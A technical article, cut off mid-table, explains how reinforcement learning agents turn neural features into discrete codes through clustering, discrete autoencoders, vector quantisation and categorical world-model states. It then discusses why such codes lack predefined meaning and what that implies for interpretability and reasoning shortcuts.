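# Discretised neural features in reinforcement learning: concepts without predefined meaning, and reasoning shortcuts

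## Agents, concepts and the question of what a symbol means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In some agents, a neural network turns each image the agent receives into a list of numbers, a further step replaces those numbers with a discrete code from a finite set, and the agent plans or acts using the codes instead of the images. Nobody decides beforehand what any code stands for.

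Suppose such an agent plays a video game well, and its programmer prints out the reason for one of its moves, "code 17, therefore go left". This is the real reason, since the agent does go left whenever code 17 comes up. But the programmer does not know what code 17 means. It might stand for a door on the left, an enemy on the right, or some mixture of things that no English word covers. She can look at the screens on which it came up and guess, but a wrong guess will not affect the agent's score, because the agent does not use her guess.

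### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

*Learning a Symbolic Planning Domain through the Interaction with Continuous Environments* (Umili, Antonioni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, a reward function that gives a number for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) uses γ = 0.999 within a game, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90% as much as an immediate one.

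A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An agent is trained to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The value of a state is the expected sum from that state onwards. Many methods learn Q(s, a), the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with a good estimate of Q can pick the action with the largest Q, and Umili and colleagues use that largest Q as the value of the state.

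All of this works on numbers. Nothing in the definitions requires the variables inside the agent to stand for anything a person would recognise.

### From images to concepts

A greyscale image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, and few decisions depend on a single pixel. A neural network therefore computes a neural feature from the image, a vector of activations that usually has far fewer numbers than the image. Discretisation replaces this continuous feature with one of finitely many values, called codes, by clustering, thresholding or quantising. Until someone interprets a code, only its index distinguishes it from the others.

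A concept is a discrete property of the input that a decision can depend on, such as "there is a door here". Every code corresponds to a concept in a weak sense, because triggering code 17, for example, is itself a property of an image, though people may have no word for it.

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural perception with explicit symbolic rules or automata. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems go wrong, divides the typical system into two parts. The concept extractor learns to map inputs to concepts. The inference layer uses the rules to map those concepts to a label or, in reinforcement learning, to a reward or an action.

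Their running example is a car with a dashboard camera. The concept extractor estimates whether the image contains a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. The inference layer has one rule: stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. For one image, the extractor might give a red light probability 0.9, a pedestrian 0.2 and a green light 0.1. If the three estimates are independent, the probability of at least one reason to stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the car stops. Anyone can follow that reasoning, provided that the variable named "red light" actually responds to red lights.

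### The symbol grounding problem

A concept's grounding is the link from raw inputs to the concept, which determines when the concept counts as present. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning of their own, and not only for the people who read them. A computer handles symbols according to rules about their shape. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. He proposed tying a set of elementary symbols to the senses and building the rest out of them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could then identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

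A reinforcement learning agent's codes are in nearly the opposite position to the words in that dictionary. The network ties the codes to pixels from the start, so they are not defined only by other symbols, but they lack a connection to words.

Harnad also separated discriminating from identifying. To discriminate is to judge whether two inputs are the same or different, which a person can do with horses and mules without knowing what either animal is. To identify is to reliably give a whole class of inputs the same response, a "name". Harnad allows the name to be arbitrary, so code 17 might already identify doors under this definition. Marconato and colleagues read him more strictly, as requiring the symbol to match the concept that people have in mind for it. In Harnad's own scheme, a network learns names from feedback that supplies them, but an algorithm that only groups features gets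 no such feedback.

Harnad conceded in a footnote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. If a machine does its job with symbols that mean nothing to it, there is no reason to demand more of them, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance in robotics and machine vision. By that standard, a game-playing agent that plays well on unnamed codes has no defect, and the missing meanings are a problem only for people who want to understand the agent. In another footnote, Harnad warned that programmers project meanings onto the symbols in their programs. He suggested that researchers might train both apes and computers in Chinese code to avoid reading too much into the results. Codes identified only by an index offer some of this protection, but only until somebody labels them.

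### Names given before training, and numbers found during it

A concept has a predefined meaning if somebody gives it one before training, through a name, a rule that uses it or labelled examples. For example, a person might write the rule "if the agent has the key and stands at a door, open the door". The word "door" has a meaning before the agent has seen any images. The writer and readers of the rule know which things count as doors, so they can test how well a door detector works.

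In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016), each type of object has a cluster index, and only one index has a predefined meaning. A plus sign moves around a small screen, where it should collect crosses and avoid circles. The program picks out the objects on the screen and compares the network activations of each one with those of the object types it already has. If they are close enough to a known type, the object joins that type, and if not, the program creates a new one. Nobody supplies the words "cross" or "circle", and the number of a type has nothing to do with its shape. The exception is type 0, which the designers reserved for "non-existent" so that they could treat an object's appearance as a change from type 0 to another type and its disappearance as a change back.

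Garnelo and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They argue that hand-written symbols get their meaning from their designers, and cannot capture the statistics of real images or adapt to an unknown environment. Symbols learned from data, in their view, connect directly to the world.

Naming a variable in advance does not guarantee that it will represent what it is named for, either. Marconato and colleagues point out that people expect the names in a rule to match what the variables respond to, because in ordinary logic programming they do. In a network that learns from correct answers alone, they may not match. The network may learn to add two digits and get every sum right while using the ten variables meant for the left digit to represent the right one. A predefined meaning still gives people a standard to check against, so they can tell that a variable named "left digit" is wrong if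 it tracks the right digit. They cannot yet check code 17 this way because it has no predefined meaning.

### The remark in the survey

Section 6.4 of Marconato and colleagues' survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, covers reinforcement learning. They write that most neuro-symbolic work in this area uses environments whose observations are already symbolic, so no grounding is needed. A smaller group of researchers works with high-dimensional inputs and discretises or clusters the neural features. The resulting concepts "lack a predefined meaning, potentially limiting the human interpretability of the agent's behavior".

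Here the survey cites work by Garnelo and colleagues, the planning system of Umili and colleagues, and the Atari agent of Hafner and colleagues. The three differ a lot in how much they leave for a person to work out.

Garnelo and colleagues' game has three shapes, and anyone can match each type number to its shape by looking at a few screens. The agent keeps a separate table of Q values for each pair of object types, indexed by the relative position of the two objects. To choose a move, it adds the values from the tables that apply and takes the action with the largest total.

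Umili and colleagues train an encoder that turns a continuous state into a row of symbols, each true or false. Ten symbols would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different codes. Another network predicts which symbols an action will switch on or off, and the agent uses these predictions to plan several steps ahead before it moves. They illustrate planning with a driver who knows that turning the key makes the symbol "turned on" true, but the symbols their system learns have no such names. They write that success in the environment "implicitly validates" the symbolic model. This is fair as a claim about planning, because if the agent reaches its goals by reasoning only over the symbols, they must keep enough of the information that the task needs. However, this success does not show that a person can tell what any particular symbol means.

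Hafner and colleagues' agent, DreamerV2, is the hardest of the three to interpret. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on imagined sequences inside that model. It was the first agent to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning behaviour purely within a separately trained world model. Part of its internal state is a set of categorical variables. *DreamingV2* (2022), which describes a later agent with a similar format, gives the size as 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations. So "code 17" would be one value of one variable among 32. The policy, a neural network with about a million parameters, takes these variables as input together with a continuous summary of earlier steps. DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, also represents part of its state with discrete categorical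 variables, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

The word "potentially" in the survey's remark is therefore justified. Marconato and colleagues make the point in a single sentence and cite no test with human readers. In the game with crosses and circles, a reader can supply the missing names with a minute's work. For DreamerV2 this would plausibly take much more work, but the missing names are only part of the difficulty, since a policy with a million parameters would be hard to follow even if every code had a perfect label.

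### Structure and reference

People who ask for an interpretable agent may want to see the structure of its decisions: which terms an action depended on, how they combined, and what the agent would have done if one had been different. Or they may want to know what the terms refer to in the world. The explanation "Code 17, therefore go left" shows the structure of a decision but not what code 17 refers to.

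Rules that link codes to moves are useful even when the meaning of the codes is unknown. With a complete list of them, a researcher can predict the agent's next move from the current code and check that it never goes right under code 17. But she cannot tell whether it goes left to reach a door or to escape an enemy, so she cannot say what it will do in a level with doors and no enemies.

Garnelo and colleagues claim that their agent provides a "humanly-comprehensible chain of justifications". When it moves up towards a rewarding object, a person can check the table for that pair of types and find a positive value for moving up. The claim is correct about structure, and the table also shows that objects of this type bring reward. But the person has to look at the screen to learn that these objects are crosses, which is easy only because the game is so simple.

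Marconato and colleagues list interpretability as a benefit of neuro-symbolic systems, because users can inspect both the concepts and the steps of inference, but they add that this benefit depends on appropriate grounding. Formal verification also depends on it. An engineer may prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" variable is true, but the proof applies to whatever makes that variable true, which may not be pedestrians.

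This kind of failure is called a reasoning shortcut. The system gives correct outputs under the given rules but grounds the concepts wrongly, as when the car mistakes pedestrians for red lights and still stops every time it should. Marconato and colleagues describe such shortcuts as "relatively underexplored" in neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning. A concept can be grounded wrongly only if it has an intended meaning, so an unnamed code is not by itself a shortcut. If code 17 comes up for every door and for nothing else, it is a good door detector even without a label. An error becomes possible when somebody labels the code "door" or uses it in a rule about doors.

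## How agents turn neural features into discrete codes

The way an agent produces a code affects what the code responds to. Researchers have used at least four methods: clustering, discrete autoencoders, vector quantisation, and categorical variables inside a world model. The methods differ most in their loss, the quantity that training reduces. Training preserves differences between images if they help to lower the loss, and can discard the others.

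Discretisation also interferes with training. A neural network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose a network outputs 0.71 and a threshold at 0.5 turns this into 1. A tiny change to 0.71 still gives 1, so the gradient is zero and the layers before the threshold learn nothing. Researchers can either discretise only after training or use a substitute for the missing gradient.

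### Clustering objects into types

Garnelo and colleagues discretised the network's features after training in their 2016 game of crosses and circles. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, to minimise the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. They trained it on 5,000 randomly generated pictures of game objects. A single layer of small filters was enough because the shapes are simple.

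The middle layer of this network holds the activations of several filters at each position in the picture. The program keeps only the positions where the strongest activation passes a threshold, so that ideally each one marks a single object. It measures the distance between an object and a known type by adding up the squared differences between their activations. Suppose there are three filters and a new object has activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). If type 1 has (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and type 2 has (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), the distances are 0.02 and 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.1, the program assigns the object to type 1.

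Garnelo and colleagues do not fix the number of types in advance, but they set by hand the cut-off that determines it. With a cut-off of 0.01, the object in the example would get a new type, and one shape might end up with two codes. With a very large cut-off, crosses and circles could fall into the same type. This would be concept collapse, in which different real concepts merge into one learned code, and the agent could no longer use the type to tell rewarding objects from harmful ones.

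The program also has to recognise an object from one frame to the next. For each possible match, it calculates

L = w₁ · 1/(1 + d) + w₂ · T + w₃ · 1/(1 + ΔN),

where d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability that an object of the old type turns into one of the new type, and ΔN is the change in the number of neighbours. If an object moves one unit and loses one neighbour, both fractions equal 1/2. The designers chose the weights w by hand too.

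The agent then records how the relative positions of nearby objects change. After each step, it updates its Q table for types i and j by

Qⁱʲ(s, a) ← Qⁱʲ(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Qⁱʲ(s′, a′) − Qⁱʲ(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the entry. If an entry is 0, α is 0.1, and the agent collects a cross worth 1 point with nothing further to gain, the entry rises to 0.1. The reward changes only these tables, never the types, so the same types served in every version of the game without retraining.

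The game had four versions, with circles alone or circles and crosses, placed either in a fixed grid or at random. In the versions with both shapes, Garnelo and colleagues measured the share of collected objects that were crosses. For their symbolic agent, this share rose from about 50% to about 70% in both layouts. They compared it with DQN, whose neural network estimates Q directly from the pixels. DQN reached 100% on the fixed grid, where moving diagonally downwards collects only crosses, but stayed at around 50% on the random layout after 1,000 epochs of 100 steps each. When both agents trained on the grid and then played random layouts, the symbolic agent again reached about 70% and DQN did no better than chance.

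These results suggest that the symbolic agent learned something about crosses in general, whereas DQN learned a route. However, the experiment does not show how much of this difference is due to the discrete types, because the symbolic agent also had built-in object tracking and relative positions, which DQN lacked. The symbolic agent could see only a limited distance and sometimes got stuck among circles. *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (2018) extended the approach to better balance generalisation and specialisation, while still learning the symbolic representation before the Q values.

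### Discrete autoencoders that supply planning rules

An autoencoder can also produce the codes itself if it compresses its input into symbols that are each true or false. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, used this idea in Latplan, a system that solves puzzles from pictures. Latplan is a planner, not a reinforcement learning agent, and it uses no reward. It learns from pairs of images showing a puzzle before and after a legal move. It then gets pictures of the starting position and the goal, and must find the moves between them.

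One of the puzzles was the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight sliding tiles and a gap. Latplan's encoder turns each 42 by 42 pixel picture of it into 36 bits. The puzzle has 9! = 362,880 arrangements, so 19 bits would be enough to give each its own code. Asai and Fukunaga chose 36, which makes training easier, but they found that with too many bits, some take random values that have no effect on the rebuilt picture. These bits have no meaning, and they can give one picture several codes.

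To get a usable gradient, they used a method called Gumbel-Softmax. For each bit, the encoder gives a probability πᵢ to each of the two values. The method adds random noise gᵢ and computes

zᵢ = softmax((gᵢ + log πᵢ)/τ),

where softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and τ is a "temperature". If the two noisy scores are 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives about 0.55 and 0.45, and a temperature of 0.7 gives about 0.81 and 0.19. Near zero, the result is almost exactly 1 and 0. Asai and Fukunaga lowered the temperature from 5 to 0.7 during training, so the bits started out soft enough to have gradients and gradually became nearly discrete. The loss was the reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the probabilities of the bits close to a chosen distribution.

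The simplest version of Latplan gets its action rules by comparing the codes before and after each move. Suppose a move changes the code from 1010 to 1001. The rule's precondition, which must hold before the move, is the whole first code. Its effects are to make the third bit false and the fourth true. Latplan writes these rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format for planning programs. This version must see every possible move, of which the 8-puzzle has 967,680, so it does not generalise. Asai and Fukunaga included it only to show that a planner could work with the learned bits.

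Asai and Fukunaga's more practical version learned from 20,000 moves. A second autoencoder reads the codes before and after a move and compresses the change into one of 128 labels, a limit the designers set. Like the bits, the labels have no predefined meaning, though one might come to stand for "slide tile 8 up". Another network learns which moves are legal. They tested this version on 100 instances of each puzzle, with a limit of three minutes per instance. When the puzzles started seven random moves from the goal, it solved 72 of the 8-puzzles with handwritten digits, and 94 and 100 of those made from two photographs. At 14 moves, it solved 6, 29 and 9. They attributed the failures to timeouts, because the search had to run the networks many times, so the low numbers are not strong evidence against the codes themselves.

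Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, a longer paper with the same main title, learned general rules and wrote them out in PDDL. In their example for the 15-puzzle, the symbols are named z0 to z199. Action a1 requires, among other things, that z36 is true and z16 is false, and it makes z60 true and z87 false. An ordinary planner found a 14-step solution using rules like these. A reader can check that the planner applied a1 correctly but can't tell from the file what z36 represents.

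Latplan's decoder turns every intermediate code back into a picture, so a person can follow the plan as a series of puzzle positions. This makes the complete codes understandable, but not the individual bits. Asai and Fukunaga wrote that the meanings of the learned propositions "are unclear to humans", and that a readable set of action rules may therefore not explain much.

#### Learning the symbols from reward as well

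Umili and colleagues brought this kind of planning into reinforcement learning in 2021. Their agent collects its own experience, and its reward influences what the symbols represent. It takes numbers as input rather than images. In the control tasks, it receives a short list of values such as the position and speed of a cart, and in the Atari game Space Invaders, it receives the 128 variables in the game's memory.

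An encoder turns this input into 200 numbers between 0 and 1, and discretisation then sets each number to 0 or 1. During the forward pass, when the network calculates its output, the later layers receive these discrete values. The backward pass calculates the gradients using the continuous values, as if no discretisation had happened. Umili and colleagues also tried Gumbel-Softmax, but with it the agent improved for a while and then failed to reach the target reward.

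The network that predicts an action's effects assigns each symbol −1 (turn off), 0 (leave unchanged) or 1 (turn on). If the current code is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the predicted effect is (0, 0, −1, 1), the next code is (1, 0, 0, 1). These predictions resemble the effects in a PDDL rule, but there is no written list of rules. The network takes the whole current code as input, so the same action can change different symbols in different states.

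The training uses three losses. In the formulas, e is the encoder, d is the decoder, Δ is the predicted effect, s and s′ are the states before and after action a, and r is the reward:

- Value loss: (Q(e(s), a) − [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(e(s′), a′)])²
- Symbol prediction loss: ‖e(s) + Δ(e(s), a) − e(s′)‖²
- State prediction loss: ‖d(e(s) + Δ(e(s), a)) − s′‖²

The value loss rewards codes that separate good situations from bad ones. The symbol prediction loss rewards codes whose changes are easy to predict, but it has a degenerate solution in which the encoder gives every state the same code and the effect is always 0. Every prediction is then correct, but the code contains no information. The state prediction loss prevents this, because no decoder can rebuild different states from one code. Umili and colleagues report that without it, training loses too much information. The decoder is used only for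 this loss and plays no part in planning.

To choose an action, the agent predicts the codes that would result from every sequence of actions up to some number of steps. With four actions and three steps, there are 4³ = 64 sequences. The agent adds up the values of the predicted codes along each sequence, takes the first action of the best one, and then plans again from the new state.

On the control tasks CartPole and Acrobot, the agent needed about as many episodes as agents that do not plan. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, it reached the target reward only with 100 symbols or more, and learned faster with 200 and faster still with 400. The state in this task is only eight numbers, so the number of symbols needed for training is a poor guide to how many separate things there are to name. There is therefore little reason to expect each symbol to stand for one everyday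 concept.

The learned symbols also helped the agent with a new task, keeping the spacecraft upright in the centre of the screen. For the reward, Umili and colleagues used the share of symbols that had the same value in the current state and the goal state. Starting from the encoder and effect network it already had, the agent learned the task faster than a DQN-type agent trained from scratch. The symbols therefore contained more information than the original task needed.

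Planning with learned symbols fails when the symbols leave out something the plan depends on. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) adds two safeguards for robots. A model that predicts effects in continuous terms checks each symbolic plan before the robot carries it out, and if the symbolic planner finds no solution, the system searches with the continuous model instead. These safeguards help the robot cope with gaps in the symbols, but they do not give the symbols names.

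### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation replaces a feature with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of K vectors. The designer chooses K, and training adjusts the vectors. For a feature z and codebook vectors e₁ to e_K, the code is

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖²,

that is, the index of the closest vector. The later layers receive eₖ in place of z.

Take a two-dimensional feature z = (0.9, 0.3) and three codebook vectors, e₁ = (0, 0), e₂ = (1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 1). The squared distances are:

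- to e₁: 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.90
- to e₂: 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10
- to e₃: 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.30

The code is 2, and the later layers receive (1, 0). They would receive the same vector if z were (0.8, 0.1), so the difference between these two features is lost.

Choosing the nearest vector has no useful gradient, for the same reason as a threshold. The standard solution comes from the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that Aaron van den Oord, Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017. It uses the straight-through gradient, which means that training calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to eₖ and applies it to z as if the two were the same. Suppose the gradient at e₂ is (0.5, −0.2) and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent then pushes the feature from (0.9, 0.3) towards (0.85, 0.32) by changing the encoder's weights.

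The copied gradient is a good approximation only if z and eₖ are close together. The full loss therefore has two more terms:

loss = reconstruction error + ‖sg(z) − eₖ‖² + β‖z − sg(eₖ)‖².

Here sg means "stop gradient", so training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The middle term moves the codebook vector towards the feature. In the example, a step of size 0.1 moves e₂ from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.06). The last term, the commitment loss, moves the feature towards the codebook vector, keeping the encoder's output near the chosen code. With β = 0.25, this term alone would move z from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.905, 0.285).

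Both this method and the clustering of Garnelo and colleagues compare distances, but their program creates a new type when nothing is close enough. A codebook has a fixed size and no distance cut-off, so every feature gets one of the existing codes. A feature at (5, 4) is far from everything in the example, yet it also gets code 2, because its squared distance to e₂ is 32, against 34 to e₃ and 41 to e₁. If someone had labelled code 2 "door" after looking at ordinary screens, that label would now apply to this feature too, even though no codebook entry is close to it.

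An agent can pass the codes to a policy or train a world model to predict the next codes. Researchers can also quantise features after training, for example by discretising the policy's memory to study it. The loss above contains only reconstruction and distance terms, so reward influences the codes only if the designer adds a loss that depends on it.

### Categorical states in a world model

DreamerV2, the Atari agent of Hafner and colleagues, samples its codes without using a codebook or computing distances. Its encoder outputs probabilities for 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible values, and the agent samples one value for each variable from those probabilities. The full sample, written as zeros and ones, has 1,024 entries, 32 of which are 1.

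A recurrent network updates the agent's continuous memory hₜ at every step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where zₜ₋₁ is the previous draw and aₜ₋₁ the previous action. The encoder reads both hₜ and the current image before it outputs the probabilities for zₜ. So the same screen can produce different codes after different histories, or simply because of the random draw. A person who collects all the screens on which one value came up will see only part of what produced it.

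Hafner and colleagues compute the gradient with a version of the straight-through method. Suppose a variable has three classes with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the agent draws the first. The later layers receive (1, 0, 0), but the backward pass treats the output as if it were the list of probabilities. Training can then make a class more or less likely even though the draw has no gradient.

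The world model's loss at each step is

−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(γₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β · KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)).

The first three terms are large when the model gives low probability to the actual image xₜ, reward rₜ and discount γₜ, which is zero when the game ends. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's probabilities q, computed using the image, are from the probabilities p that the model predicts without it. This term is small when the model can predict the codes, so it discourages encoding unpredictable details that help little in rebuilding the image. For Atari, β is 0.1.

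The KL term can shrink because the predictions improve or because the codes get less informative. Hafner and colleagues mainly wanted better predictions, so they weighted the gradient that trains the predictions at 0.8 and the gradient that changes the codes at 0.2. This beat the usual equal weighting on 44 of the 55 games.

When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping DreamerV2's states, performance fell on 51 of the 55 games. When they did the same with the reward loss, performance fell on 22 games and rose on 15. So the codes mostly record what helps to redraw the screen, and may leave out things that matter for the game. DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suggest this is because the ball, the most important object, takes up only one pixel and so contributes almost nothing to the image loss.

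Hafner and colleagues chose discrete (categorical) variables for performance and did not claim that the variables are interpretable. The previous version of the agent used continuous variables with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Categorical variables did better on 42 games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5. Hafner and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest, among other possible reasons, that categorical variables suit sudden changes, such as entering a new room or an enemy disappearing.

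The policy reads both hₜ and zₜ. It learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps while the world model stays fixed, so training the policy never changes the codes. Since hₜ depends only on earlier codes and actions, all the information the policy receives about the images has passed through discrete codes. But an action may depend on a code from many steps ago that is now stored only in the continuous memory hₜ, so labelling every current code would still leave some of the agent's decisions unexplained.

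### The training signals compared

The table lists Latplan and the agent of Umili and colleagues in separate rows because only one of them learns from reward. None of the methods uses human labels for its codes.

| Design | Training signal for the codes | Number of codes | What uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Garnelo and colleagues) | Image reconstruction, then grouping by distance | Depends on a cut-off set by hand | Q tables for pairs of object types |
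| Discrete autoencoder, Latplan (Asai and Fukunaga) | Image reconstruction and a target distribution for the bits | 36 bits, set by the designers | A symbolic planner |
| Discrete autoencoder with reward (Umili and colleagues) | Reward, prediction of the next code and prediction of the next state | Usually 200 bits, set by the designers | A planner that looks a few steps ahead |
| Vector quantisation | Reconstruction, plus the distance between features and codebook vectors | K codebook vectors, set by the designer | A policy or a world model |
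| Categorical states, DreamerV2 (Hafner and colleagues) | Mostly image reconstruction, with reward, end of game and predictability of the codes | 32 variables of 32 classes, set by the designers | A world model, and a policy that also reads a continuous memory |

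## Why a learned code has no meaning fixed in advance

No person labels the codes in any of these designs, so what a code stands for depends on the loss, the data and the structure of the network. The number assigned to each code is arbitrary, which is harmless. But the loss, data and structure may also fail to determine which images share a code. This is more serious, because relabelling a code that covers both doors and enemies will not separate them.

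### Swapping the numbers changes nothing

Training affects the codes only through what the later layers compute from them, such as a reconstructed image or a predicted value. No term in the loss depends on whether doors are assigned code 17 or code 4.

Suppose an encoder f gives each image x one of K codes, and the later layers g turn this code into an output, g(f(x)). Let π be a permutation, which is any way of exchanging the K numbers among the codes. Replace the encoder by π(f(x)), and replace the later layers by a version that first reverses the exchange, g(π⁻¹(c)). The output is now

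g(π⁻¹(π(f(x)))) = g(f(x)),

which is what it was before. The rebuilt image, the predicted reward, the chosen action and the loss all stay the same. More data cannot help to choose between the two versions, because the equation holds for every possible image.

Five codes have 5! = 120 equivalent labellings. Codes 1 to 5 might stand for door, key, enemy, wall and floor in one labelling, and for key, wall, door, floor and enemy in another. The labelling an agent learns depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, so someone who trains the same agent twice cannot reuse the labels from the first run. DreamerV2 has 32 variables with 32 values each, and reordering the variables and the values within each one gives (32!)³³ equivalent labellings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁹.

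The argument assumes that the later layers can change along with the codes. Garnelo and colleagues' type 0 is an exception, because the designers' program treats it as "non-existent". A handwritten rule about doors also fixes part of the later layers, so codes can be exchanged only if the rule's output stays the same. Marconato and colleagues note that if the rules are learned too, permuting a concept's values gives a solution that is equivalent after renaming. Renaming keeps every distinction between images, so a person who knows the permutation can undo it with a lookup table.

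### Rewards leave the groups open as well

An agent that sees only the code treats all the images that receive code 17 as a single situation. Researchers call this grouping state abstraction, and have asked how much it can leave out before the agent's decisions suffer. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the existing answers into one theory. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises that theory as five kinds of grouping, listed here from the strictest to the loosest.

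| What the grouping preserves | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| The model: rewards, and the chance of moving to each group | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of each action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
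| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, states the condition for preserving the model. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a),

where R is the reward, T is the probability of the next state, and the sums run over all states s′ in G. A grouping that preserves only optimal values can drop more. For example, it may merge a state that leads to a certain, middling outcome with one that leads to a gamble of the same average value.

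Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world whose states have four variables: the agent's coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour by a step, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Another raises the counter with a fixed penalty. A grouping of states that preserves the optimal value of every action must keep X, Y and the colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, which affects only the penalty for an action the agent should not take. One that preserves the best action alone needs only X. If the colour and counter have ten values each, they have 100 combinations at every position. The first grouping reduces these to 10, and the other two reduce them to 1. So whether a code in this world records colour depends on what the code has to preserve, even though colour is a good concept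 to a person.

#### An invented game with three shapes

In an invented game, the agent meets one object at a time and either collects it or skips it. Collecting a cross gives a reward of +1, collecting a circle or a square gives −1, and skipping gives 0. The next object is equally likely to be a cross, a circle or a square, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has an average value of 10/3, so discounted future rewards add 0.9 × 10/3 = 3 to the value of every choice. Collecting a cross therefore has a total value of 4, collecting a circle or a square has a value of 2, and skipping any object has a value of 3.

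Circles and squares have the same rewards and the same effect on what comes next, so an agent can merge them even under the strictest grouping in the table. The resulting code stands for no single shape. A person might call it "bad object", but this would be her own summary of a group that formed because the reward did not separate its members.

Changing the rewards changes which merges are allowed. If collecting a square lost the agent 5 points instead of 1, that action would have a value of −2, so a grouping that preserves the optimal value of every action would have to separate squares from circles. A grouping that preserves the best action and its value could still merge them, because the best action for both is to skip, with a value of 3. If some crosses were golden and worth 2 points, a grouping that preserves only the best action could merge them with ordinary crosses, since the agent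 should collect both.

Extra codes do not determine the grouping either. Suppose each shape comes in a light and a dark version, making six kinds of picture, and the agent uses all three of its codes. Eight groupings keep crosses apart from the other shapes. One splits the crosses by shade and puts the other four kinds together. The other seven keep the crosses together and divide the other four kinds into two groups. Only one of the eight groupings matches the three shapes, but the reward is the same for all of them.

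#### Is a code's role in decisions already its meaning?

One could reply that a code's meaning is the part it plays in the agent's decisions. If code 2 covers circles and squares, makes the agent skip them, and is paired with a predicted loss of one point for collecting one, then it means "something to skip". Renumbering the code does not change this meaning, because the new number takes over both the group and the role.

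But the role does not determine what the code refers to. "Circle or square", "anything except a cross" and "harmful object" all fit the training screens. If the designers add triangles worth +1 and the encoder gives them code 2, only "anything except a cross" still fits. A person cannot predict from code 2's role so far whether the encoder will do this.

A code's role also depends on the task. In *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomez, Quijano and Giraldo (2020) give the example of someone who rents a car and chooses between a shorter route with a fuel station and a longer one with a charging point. If the destination is nearby, the shorter route is best for every car, so distinguishing electric cars from the rest gains nothing. If it is far away, the driver has to refuel or recharge on the way, and the best route depends on the type of car. Gomez and colleagues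 therefore define a concept across several tasks, as a set of states in which the agent acts alike within each task, though its action may differ between tasks. In the invented game, squares and circles would stay grouped together indefinitely under a single task, but a second task that rewarded squares and punished circles would force the agent to distinguish them.

### Reconstruction and the number of codes

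A reconstruction loss, by contrast, separates things that look different even if they are worth the same. With enough codes, it will separate circles from squares. But it may also separate light crosses from dark ones, or crosses on the left of the screen from those on the right, because these differences change pixels too.

Suppose the same six kinds of picture are equally common, and position is ignored. Suppose also that the sum of squared pixel differences is 16 between two different shapes of the same shade, 4 between the light and dark versions of one shape, and 20 when both shape and shade differ. The best picture a decoder can output for a code is the average of the pictures in that code's group, so these numbers determine the error of each grouping.

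| Number of codes | Grouping with the lowest error | Average error per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One shape alone, the other two merged | 3.67 |
| 3 | One code per shape | 1.00 |
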